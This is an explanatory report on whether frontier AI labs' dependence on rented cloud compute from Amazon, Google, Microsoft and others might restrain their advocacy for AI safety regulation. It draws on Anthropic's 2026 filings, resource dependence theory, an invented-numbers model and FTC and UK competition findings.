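# Cloud Computing Dependence and AI Labs' Advocacy for Safety Measures

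## Which AI labs rent their computing power, and from whom

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, run on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centers. Some of the labs that develop these models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), rent most of their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Several of those providers also own shares in the labs, sell the labs' models to their own customers and build competing models.

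Some labs also press governments and their own industry for measures to reduce the risks of AI. A cloud provider may dislike such measures because they could slow its sales or restrict its own AI business. No published study appears to have directly measured whether a lab's need for computing power makes it less willing to ask for them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from theory, contracts and company filings, individual disputes, the labs' public positions, and research on other industries where money might discourage people from speaking out.

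### Why labs need so much compute, and why they rent it

Compute means the chips, data centers and power that a lab uses to train and run its models. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. To train it, a lab has it predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and adjusts the numbers after each batch to make later predictions slightly better. Each adjustment requires arithmetic across the network, and tens of thousands of chips share the work for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. Producing an answer with the finished model takes far less computation than training, but the lab needs compute for as long as people use the model, because each word of each answer requires another pass through the network.

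Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. A lab that lost part of its compute would fall behind on its next model and lose sales of its current one.

Labs rent mainly because they are young. Muppidi and Huang point out in *Future in motion* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the cash and credit history to buy chips and build data centers, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of the money on their cloud services. Anthropic still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the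 end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies build the sites and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay.

Changing provider is slow, partly because engineers tune the code that runs a model to a particular kind of chip, and that code needs reworking before it runs well on another kind. Amazon rents out its own Trainium chips, Google its tensor processing units (TPUs), and most other providers Nvidia chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a software layer that Anthropic has built to spread its work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. Even so, Anthropic warns in its filing that moving workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan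 Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

Spare capacity is also hard to find. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, described a huge shortage of the power and labour that AI needs in September 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice when demand outran its contracted capacity, and by its own account paid far more than long contracts cost. New sites take time to open. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a data center in West Virginia from Nscale, a London startup, and the first chips there should start work late in 2027.

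Compute dependence is how much a lab would suffer if a provider withheld, delayed or repriced compute, given the lab's alternatives. The size of the bill is a poor measure of dependence, because a small contract for capacity that nobody else could supply before 2028 may make a lab more dependent than a large contract for chips that ten companies rent out.

### The relationships, lab by lab

The best public record concerns Anthropic, because US law required it to file an S-1, a registration statement that describes the business and its risks, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, and amended the document on November 2 and November 10. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms that the offering raised $81.3 billion.

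OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that its share sale will not happen this year. Its rows in the table are therefore based on company announcements and press reports, as are those for Mistral and Meta. These sources are older and less precise than Anthropic's filing, and later deals may have made the rows out of date. The Anthropic rows follow the November 2 amendment.

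| Lab | Provider | Provider's other roles | Size of commitment | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | Investor, rival, sales channel | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Investor, rival, sales channel | $110 billion, to April 2036 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Investor, rival, sales channel | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 |
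| Anthropic | Broadcom (leased equipment) | Investor | About $161 billion | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Rival, through xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, cancellable | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda | Cloud startups, not rival labs | $44.6 billion and $41.3 billion | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Investor, rival, sales channel | $250 billion | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Partner in the Stargate data center venture | About $300 billion (press reports) | September 2025 |
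| OpenAI | Amazon | Investor, rival | $38 billion, later raised by $100 billion | November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Mistral | CoreWeave, Microsoft; also a data center of its own | Microsoft: small investor, rival, sales channel | 18,000 Nvidia chips planned for its own first site | June 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Parent company | None: in-house supply | 2026 |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centers; also CoreWeave and Google | Google: rival | $14.2 billion to CoreWeave; over $10 billion to Google (press reports) | August–September 2025 |
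| xAI | SpaceX | Parent company | None: SpaceX owns the Colossus data centers | 2026 |

A sales channel, in the third column, is a provider's marketplace through which its customers buy a lab's models.

### What the totals for Anthropic include

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $417 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they include different things.

- **$417 billion.** Agreements in place by early 2026, for 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a confidential draft that Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes. Fortune added $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031, and so reached $542 billion to $567 billion.
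- **$518 billion.** Reuters' figure of September 29, from a confidential draft, for the least that Anthropic expected to spend over ten years. About 80 percent was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.
- **About $800 billion.** Sums that outsiders worked out from October 26 onward, while the public filing still left its own total blank. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding firm commitments to possible spending on different terms, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains.
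- **$895.4 billion.** Anthropic's own total in the November 2 amendment, for purchases and leases running to 2045. Some $213.8 billion of it depends on financing, sites or regulatory approval that may not come, or on contracts that allow termination.
- **$900.9 billion.** The same measure in the November 10 amendment, and the newest figure.

The last two totals exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. New contracts account for part of the growth since September. The maximum for SpaceX alone rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion between the drafts.

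Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, compete with it and sell its models. Anthropic's minimum payments to these three providers total $276.2 billion, a little under a third of its $900.9 billion in commitments as of November 2, and their share is more relevant to the question of influence than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the sum due in the twelve months after September 30 at $70.7 billion. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, before the share sale, so it is not about to run out of money, but it could not quickly buy replacement capacity with that cash.

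### Owning, renting from one provider, renting from several

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI run mostly or entirely on compute that they or their parent companies own, so no outside provider can cut them off. They have a different constraint. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of a company that sells cloud services and would have to obey any rule on data centers or large models. SpaceX, xAI's parent, now also rents compute to others.

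Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, an arrangement that loosened only in January 2025. None of the labs in the table has an exclusive cloud provider today. A provider's displeasure would matter most to a lab with only one provider, because the lab could not switch to another at short notice.

Anthropic and now OpenAI buy computing power from several providers, as does Mistral on a far smaller scale. This lets a lab move work if its relationship with one provider deteriorates, though less freely than the number of contracts suggests. Broadcom, which leases Anthropic about $161 billion of equipment, also makes Google's TPUs, so Anthropic's reliance on Google's chip designs probably goes well beyond its contract with Google's cloud. The startups are less reliable suppliers. Patience, an industry analyst, notes that Anthropic may terminate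 a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda after Lambda missed a deadline, and that Nscale has yet to find financing for its part. If those projects fail, the work would shift back towards the largest clouds, which Patience thinks already have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs. Under Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to reduce this reliance, outside partners supply land, power and operations while Anthropic leases the capacity itself. Anthropic would no longer be renting that capacity from a competitor, but it would still be renting.

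The main deals came in this order:

- **2019:** Microsoft invests in OpenAI and becomes its exclusive cloud provider.
- **2023:** Amazon and Google agree to invest in Anthropic, which buys compute from both.
- **January 2025:** Microsoft gives up exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity.
- **September to November 2025:** OpenAI signs with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic commits $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft and Nvidia pledge to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.
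- **April 2026:** Anthropic signs for TPU capacity with Google and Broadcom, and commits more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, as AP's *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026) reports.
- **May to October 2026:** Anthropic adds SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, and AMD agrees to sell it servers and to invest up to $5 billion.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic goes public. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC buy $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the offering.

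### How much the providers depend on the labs

When a cloud provider also depends on a lab's business, its threat to cut off the lab's computing power is less believable.

Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion commercial backlog, meaning contracts signed but not yet delivered. The share can be larger for a small provider. Nscale's contract with Anthropic is worth about $45 billion, and Nscale has told prospective investors that it has around $51 billion in contracted revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. If the second figure includes the first, which is unclear from the report, Anthropic accounts for nearly nine-tenths of Nscale's contracted revenue. Amazon and Google publish no comparable figures for Anthropic. Their filings include their Anthropic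 deals only within larger totals, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, which gives them a second reason to want it to prosper. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that each stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The stakes bring little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists Google and Amazon among them.

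Sales also tie the companies together. The three big clouds' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Reuters estimated that the providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. A provider that drove Anthropic away would lose its share of those fees, and Anthropic would have to replace the revenue from that provider's marketplace through other channels.

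While compute stays this scarce, most of these providers can find a new customer in months, but a customer may wait more than a year for a new building. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Nscale's West Virginia site in March 2026 and dropped out in the summer; by late August Anthropic had taken its place. Google is in a weaker position here than a company renting out Nvidia chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports a warning from an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA that TPUs are harder to lease again because fewer customers can use them.

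Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any provider has used its position. It does show that Anthropic's management has considered the possibility.

### What counts as safety advocacy, and how to test for restraint

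Safety advocacy means a lab's public or private efforts to obtain laws, standards or industry agreements that reduce AI risks. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the New York Times in 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and in September 2026 he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

Criticizing a provider is different from advocating for laws that would affect it. A lab might say that Amazon's own models lack adequate safeguards, or that Google releases products too early, without calling for any law. It might also back a law that would cost its provider a lot of money without mentioning the provider. Looking only for open criticism would therefore miss much of what a dependent lab might leave unsaid.

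Internal safety work is a separate category that covers what a lab does to its own models, such as testing them, delaying a release or pausing a training run. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He was an interested party, and he was addressing new shareholders that day. The promise concerns Anthropic's own conduct, and a lab could keep such a promise while staying quiet about rules for everyone else.

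The testable question is whether the same lab would have said more if it had owned its compute. Comparing Anthropic with Meta or Google DeepMind can't answer this, because the labs that own compute belong to large companies with their own reasons to resist regulation. If Anthropic spoke out more than Google DeepMind, that would not show that renting does no harm. It is more useful to follow one lab as its dependence changes, or to compare what it says on subjects where its provider has much at stake with what it says where the provider has little. Other factors complicate both comparisons. For example, Anthropic's revenue, headcount and political exposure grew along with its compute bill, and any of these could change how it speaks. Owning compute would also bring pressure, since a lab that bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centers would answer to the lenders and shareholders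 who financed them.

Anticipatory restraint, in which a lab stays silent or softens its speech to avoid displeasing a partner who has made no threat, may also leave no trace. From outside, it looks the same as having nothing to say. Evidence against such restraint is easier to see, because a lab that publicly backs a measure its supplier opposes has plainly not been silenced on that point. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei's 2025 call for controls on chip exports to China drew a public rebuke from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia still pledged up to $10 billion to Anthropic that November. This counts against the idea that suppliers always punish such speech, but it is weaker evidence about cloud providers, since Nvidia sells chips rather than renting out data centers, and Anthropic was already running much of its work on chips from Amazon and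 Google.

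## Theory: how a supplier might influence what its customer says

A supplier may influence what a customer says without ever threatening it, or may have no influence despite having every means of retaliating. Sociologists and economists have studied both possibilities since the 1960s, mostly in friendships, mergers and government contracts. Their work suggests hypotheses about AI labs, but testing them requires evidence about the labs themselves.

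### Power as the other side's dependence

It means little to call a company powerful without saying over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship, and he tied it to dependence. One party depends on another more if it badly wants something the other controls, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere at a reasonable cost. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Emerson set the two equal:

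- Power of the provider over the lab = dependence of the lab on the provider
- Power of the lab over the provider = dependence of the provider on the lab

The gap between the two is the stronger side's power advantage.

Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when the provider demands something the lab does not want to give. A provider can therefore have a great deal of power over a lab even in a year without open conflict. Emerson also did not limit power to the goods that two parties exchange. In his example, a person depends on another for love and respect and lets that person draw them into crime. By the same reasoning, a lab's need for chips could affect what it says about a law.

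Emerson also noticed that the weaker party may change its values until compliance hurts less, which he called cost reduction. A lab's staff might gradually come to think that a rule their provider dislikes is bad. They wouldn't feel silenced, and the lab would be just as dependent as before.

On this account, a lab can reduce the imbalance by needing less compute, finding other providers, making itself more valuable to the provider, or joining with other customers so that the provider has nobody else to sell to. Anthropic has found other providers. But a provider can also find other customers. In Emerson's example, two children who have only each other to play with take turns. When one of them meets a third child, the one with the new playmate needs the first less and slowly starts to dominate. A cloud provider that signs a second lab is in much the same position as the child with two playmates.

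### When dependence leads to compliance

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik applied this reasoning to organisations and founded resource dependence theory. According to Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, they set three conditions for strong dependence: the resource is important, the supplier has discretion over who gets it, and there are few alternatives. Every organisation needs electricity, for example, but an electric company usually cannot refuse to sell it, so the need gives the company little control over its customers. Access to compute is less protected. A signed contract limits what a provider can withhold, but the provider may still have some choice over delivery dates, renewals and new capacity.

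An organisation that depends on an important resource becomes vulnerable when the supply might change, but not while it is ample and steady. AI labs face this risk while chips and power are scarce.

An organisation facing a demand can comply, hide what it is doing, look for other suppliers, or try to gain some control over the party making the demand. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, warns that compliance tends to bring further demands, because the other side takes its success as a sign that pressure works. He also considers it a serious gap that Pfeffer and Salancik described these responses without explaining when an organisation would choose one over another. The theory would therefore fit both a lab that fell silent and a lab that defied its provider.

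The evidence for the theory also has weaknesses. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) points out that much of the early work compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the companies in them. The 1978 book reported that competitors often shared directors, yet US law had forbidden this since 1914. The book probably found this because its industry categories were so broad that they grouped paint makers with drug companies. Most of this research also concerns mergers and boards, which are very different from public statements about regulation.

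Researchers know less about why a strong company would leave its power unused than about how it would use it. *Hold Back or Held Back?* (Crook, Craighead and Autry, 2017) addressed this gap for buyers and suppliers. The same question arises for cloud providers, because a threat requires the willingness to punish a lab as well as the ability.

### Leaving, complaining and mutual dependence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation (exit) and complaining to it (voice). Lowenstein (2025) recounts that the book grew out of an observation about Nigeria's railways. Their poor service caused little public demand for reform because the angriest freight customers, who were the most likely to complain, had easily switched to private trucks. Hirschman also thought that complaints work only if the customer could conceivably leave.

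What Hirschman calls "voice" is a complaint to the organisation itself, whereas safety advocacy usually addresses lawmakers, the public or other companies. A lab that can easily change provider has less reason to complain to its current one, but this doesn't reduce its reasons to argue for a law. Hirschman's point that easy exit weakens voice therefore has little bearing on safety advocacy. His point that voice needs a possible exit does apply, because a lab that can leave has less to fear from angering its provider.

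The provider might also suffer if the relationship ended. In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) complained that resource dependence theory had become more of an "appealing metaphor" than a basis for testable research. They distinguished power imbalance, which is the difference between the two sides' dependence, from mutual dependence, which is how much the two sides need each other overall. Earlier writers had conflated the two.

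Suppose, on an invented scale of ten, that a lab's dependence on its provider is 9 and the provider's dependence on the lab is 7. A second lab scores 3 and its provider scores 1. The imbalance is 2 in both cases, but a quarrel would do far more damage to the first pair. When Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, they found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarise the reasoning as being that the weaker firm is better able to overcome the stronger one's resistance when both need each other.

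Piskorski and Casciaro later argued that a power advantage can hurt the company that has it. The stronger side takes a larger share of the gains, but the weaker side trades less with a partner it considers unfair. Above a certain level of mutual dependence, the stronger side earns less than it would from an equal share of the gains from more trade. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction. If the same holds for compute, a cloud provider that bullied a major lab into silence might lose more in future business than it gained.

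The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the largest technology companies, applies similar ideas to AI. It argues that partnerships between cloud providers and labs are moving from exclusivity to mutual dependence. It says the providers profit if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because their own costs fall. Either way, they want demand for AI to grow. This argument is about profit, and applying it to what labs say in public requires a further inference. If the account is right, a provider should object more to a call for slower AI development than to a safety test that reassures customers.

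### Six ways the influence could work

The simplest way for a cloud provider to influence a lab is an explicit threat. An executive at the provider could tell the lab that new capacity will arrive late, or that the next contract will cost more, unless the lab drops its support for a bill. There would probably be messages, meeting notes and witnesses, which a lawsuit or an official inquiry could uncover. Outsiders might also notice the lab changing its position soon after a meeting. But executives who expect lawsuits have good reason to make threats by telephone, so a lack of written records is weak evidence that nobody made one.

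In anticipatory restraint, the lab's policy staff guess what the provider would dislike and leave it out of a letter to lawmakers, without any message from the provider. Successive drafts could show the cuts, and former employees could describe them. Without either, an outsider would have to look for a pattern, such as a lab commenting on most AI bills but not on those that affect its provider, especially when a contract is close to renewal. If staff have already adopted the provider's views through cost reduction, even the drafts would show no cuts.

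Shareholding could give a cloud provider and a lab a shared interest, though mostly by giving the provider a reason to want the lab to succeed. Anthropic owns no stake in Amazon comparable to Amazon's stake in Anthropic, so its reasons for deference are indirect. A large shareholder might help to fund Anthropic again, or lower its share price by selling. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders control an organisation largely by influencing who runs it. Non-voting shares remove the most direct way of doing that. The clearest sign that shareholding influences a lab would be deference to a shareholder from which the lab rented little or no compute.

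A provider could also put pressure on a lab through its marketplace, by displaying the lab's models less prominently or paying its salespeople more for selling its own, without changing the compute contract. The AI Now Institute counts control over paths to market among the advantages that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over Oracle and CoreWeave. The three big marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, so the pressure could be considerable. If a provider did this, the lab's sales through that marketplace would fall while its direct sales held steady. A better rival model could have the same effect, so the timing of the fall would help to distinguish the two causes.

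A cloud provider might also influence a lab less directly, through a trade association to which both belong. Davis and Cobb place association membership among the less constraining ways for a company to manage its dependence on others. But the association may oppose a bill that the lab favours, and the lab must then contradict the association or say nothing. This mechanism is easier to trace than the others because there are membership lists, public comments and lobbying disclosures. These records would show that the lab and the association disagreed, but they would rarely show whether anyone had asked the lab to keep quiet.

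Fixed costs can make caution expensive even if the provider has no opinion about it. Under a take-or-pay commitment, a customer pays a minimum sum for compute even if it doesn't use all of it. Anthropic's payments for the year after September 2026 average about $17.7 billion a quarter, and it would still owe most of that during a three-month halt in training, although it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. A lab under this pressure would support testing and disclosure more readily than delay, and its filings would show its commitments growing as its support for delay fell. A lab that had borrowed to build its own data centers would face the same pressure.

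### Why a dependent lab might still speak freely

Providers compete for large customers, so a lab that offends one may be welcome at another, which would gain years of revenue and a well-known customer. If this competition protects labs, a lab that criticised its provider should still get good terms from that provider's rivals. A shortage of computing capacity weakens the protection, because rivals with none to spare cannot take on the lab. Size also helps a lab. Scott and Davis, in a textbook on organisations, note that large ones have more influence over their partners and regulators, and quote Pfeffer and Salancik's view that they can better resist immediate pressure. Anthropic's growth since 2023 should therefore have raised its bargaining power as well as its compute bill.

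Providers may also profit from a lab's reputation for safety. A bank choosing a model through Amazon's marketplace may prefer one from a company known for caution, and Amazon then earns a fee on the sale. Public advocacy can make that reputation more believable, especially when the lab supports a rule that would cost it money. Such a provider would likely mention the lab's safety work in its own marketing and not object when the lab asks for rules on models. However, the bank mainly wants a safe product, and a lab can earn much of the same reputation by testing its own models, without supporting any law. The provider's tolerance may therefore not extend to laws that hurt its business.

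A third source of protection is the provider's influence with government. Davis and Cobb describe a large Michigan real estate firm that faced an unwanted takeover and persuaded the state legislature to pass a law preventing it. A cloud provider with that kind of access could defend a lab in a dispute with officials, and it would have a financial reason to do so if it owned shares in the lab and sold its models. A lab that expected this help could take public positions it would otherwise consider too risky. Court filings, public statements and continued sales of the lab's models would be signs of such help. But most large clouds also sell to governments, and a provider worried about its own contracts might urge the lab to give in. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is an obvious place to look for either response.

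Finally, some safety rules favour large incumbents, so a lab and its cloud provider may both want them. Suppose a compulsory audit costs every developer $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a lab with sales of $30 billion, but 20 percent for a startup with sales of $100 million. The large lab and its providers would probably sign the same letters supporting the audit, and both would prefer audits and licences to a rule whose cost grows with size, such as a levy on compute. Even loud advocacy for the audit would be poor evidence of the lab's independence, because the lab could campaign for it without upsetting anyone it depends on.

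### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations might combine. The lab and all the figures here are invented. The lab wants to support a bill that its provider opposes, and it speaks if the benefit of doing so exceeds

p × s × d × R

where p is the chance that the provider retaliates, s is the share of the lab's capacity affected, d is how long the loss lasts in years, and R is the lab's yearly revenue. The formula assumes that losing a tenth of capacity means losing a tenth of revenue.

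Let R be $30 billion, s be 0.1 and d be 0.5. Retaliation would then cost the lab 0.1 × 0.5 × $30 billion, or $1.5 billion. If the lab thinks there is a 2 percent chance of retaliation, the expected cost of speaking is $30 million. At 20 percent it is $300 million. Suppose the lab values its support for the bill at $100 million, counting both its reputation and the chance that the bill prevents harm. It speaks if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below a little under 7 percent, so it speaks at 2 percent and stays silent at 20 percent.

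The lab's decision depends on what it believes about p. A lab that puts the chance of retaliation at 20 percent stays silent even if its provider would never retaliate, which is anticipatory restraint. If the lab speaks once and nothing happens, it will probably lower its estimate and speak more easily the next time, but a lab that never speaks won't find out that its estimate was too high.

If a second provider can immediately replace four-fifths of the lost capacity, the share affected falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the loss from $1.5 billion to $300 million. Even with a 20 percent chance of retaliation, the expected cost is only $60 million, so the lab speaks. The threat is also worth less to the first provider, which may lower p. If p were 5 percent, the expected cost would be $15 million.

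Emergency capacity is expensive, though. If the replacement cost an extra $200 million, retaliation would cost the lab $500 million in total. At a 20 percent chance of retaliation, the expected cost would be back to $100 million, which is what the lab thinks its support is worth. If the second provider had no spare capacity for six months, the lab would be no better off than with one provider.

Splitting the work between two providers also does little to protect the lab if both oppose the bill. Suppose each supplies half of the lab's compute, and each has a 20 percent chance of withholding a tenth of what it supplies. The lab's expected cost is $150 million from each provider, or $300 million in all, the same as with a single provider. Contracts with several providers protect a lab much less when it supports a measure that would cost the whole cloud industry money than when it upsets only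 one provider.

The formula doesn't account for how a lab would adapt. A lab that lost a tenth of its chips would probably cut research before sales, so the immediate loss might be smaller and the damage to its next model larger. The formula also ignores the provider's own losses from retaliating, which would include marketplace fees and some of the value of its shares. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* includes this side of the bargain. Members lose something by either leaving or speaking up, the leadership can prevent departures by changing its policy, and members who use their voice get a share of what everyone gains when they stay. A lab that its provider badly wants to keep could ask for a similar share of the gains, including the freedom to disagree in public.

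### Predictions that separate the explanations

Several of these mechanisms could explain a lab's silence on any single bill. They differ more in how the lab's behaviour would change if its circumstances changed.

| Change | Expected effect on the lab's advocacy |
|---|---|
| A new provider offers ample spare capacity | Under threats or anticipatory restraint, the lab speaks more freely about its old provider. Fixed costs predict no such change, and more reluctance to slow down if the new contract adds to the bill. |
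| The compute shortage ends | Fear of retaliation fades. Long contracts at old prices still make delay expensive. |
| A provider sells its shares in the lab | The lab defers to it less if shareholding was the cause. If compute was the cause, little changes. |
| The lab's direct sales overtake marketplace sales | The lab speaks more freely if it feared losing the sales channel. |
| The lab leaves a joint trade association | It soon supports measures that the association opposed. |
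| A proposed rule exempts small developers | Support from large labs weakens if they wanted the rule as a barrier to competitors. |

The most useful prediction is that if dependence on a provider restrains a lab, the lab should hold back most on measures that cost that provider money, and little or not at all on measures that don't. The lab should also be more willing to support a rule that burdens only a provider from which it rents very little. If fixed costs are responsible instead, the lab should resist whatever delays its models, regardless of who pays for the rule.

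Many rules that hurt a provider also hurt the lab, because the provider can pass on its costs through higher prices. The best test of the provider's influence is therefore a measure that would be expensive for the provider and cheap for the lab. A duty on cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute might qualify. So might a rule that made it cheaper to move work from one cloud to another. Such a rule is not a safety measure, but it would make a good comparison because the lab would benefit from it directly, and its own costs could not explain its silence. Labs ignore many bills because they lack time or interest, so silence on either measure would be stronger evidence of influence if the lab regularly comments on similar rules.

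## Contracts and filings: what cloud providers are entitled to do

The contract between a cloud provider and a lab partly determines how much pressure the provider can put on the lab. Most of these contracts are secret, but outsiders know some of the terms because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, made five companies hand over documents in 2024, and because Anthropic had to describe its business relationships to investors in 2026.

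### The FTC's study of three partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer written questions about their business, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It requested their agreements, the reasoning behind them, and information on product releases, oversight rights and competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what the commission's staff learned about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' internal documents, which are more reliable than their press releases.

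At least one partnership let the provider's senior executives consult with the lab or advise it. One gave the provider input on a subject that the FTC redacted, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Providers had used these rights to varying degrees. Advance notice could matter for safety advocacy because it lets a provider object before the lab announces a decision. The published text does not show whether "important decisions" included positions on laws.

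The cloud providers had limited formal control over the labs. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports that the staff cite. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings but not vote, until it gave up the seat in 2024.

Some contracts also restricted how labs could sell their models. One effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on the provider's cloud. It also prevented the lab from attracting customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there. Such terms would make it harder for a lab to reduce its reliance on the provider's marketplace. Several partnerships limited the benefits that a lab could share with other cloud companies.

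Press reports had claimed that all three partnerships gave the provider a share of the lab's revenue, including revenue from the lab's direct sales. Internal documents confirmed that several partnerships involved revenue sharing, but the FTC blacked out how it worked.

The providers also learned a lot about the labs' business. At least one could see how many customers used the lab's own service and received weekly figures on revenue trends. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One provider internally described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would be needed in the future. A provider with this information might know when a lab was about to run short of chips, and so when a threat would be most effective. The study reports no case of a provider using the information this way.

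The FTC removed names and commercial details to protect the companies' secrets, so outsiders often can't tell which lab accepted a particular term. The information is also old, and Anthropic has since grown much larger and signed new contracts, in which it may have negotiated better terms.

FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study but objected to its fifth section, where the staff discussed how the partnerships might affect access to chips and talent, the cost of changing provider, and competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of only three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He didn't dispute the staff's account of the contracts, and he agreed that the FTC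 should stop large technology companies from using control of AI developers to weaken competition.

The dispute therefore does not cover the findings on consultation, exclusivity and information. Some facts in the fifth section also do not depend on the staff's predictions. For example, changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership.

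Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also raised the question of whether contracts between these companies might contain terms that change consumer products in ways that restrict users' free speech. Whether a contract restricts what a lab itself says about regulation is a similar question, but the FTC did not ask about it directly in any of its five sets of questions.

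### What the UK authority decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It had to decide whether a provider had gained at least "material influence" over a lab's commercial policy, the lowest level of influence that can make a deal count as a merger in UK law. A shareholder can have material influence without a majority of votes, and the authority can consider commercial and financial dependence when assessing it.

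In September 2024 the authority decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold and the two companies' combined share of the market was too small. The decision therefore provides almost no evidence about Amazon's influence. Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so its UK sales are probably above £70 million now.

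The November 2024 decision on Google is more informative. The authority found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. But Anthropic's contracts with Google were far smaller then, so the finding may not describe the relationship in 2026.

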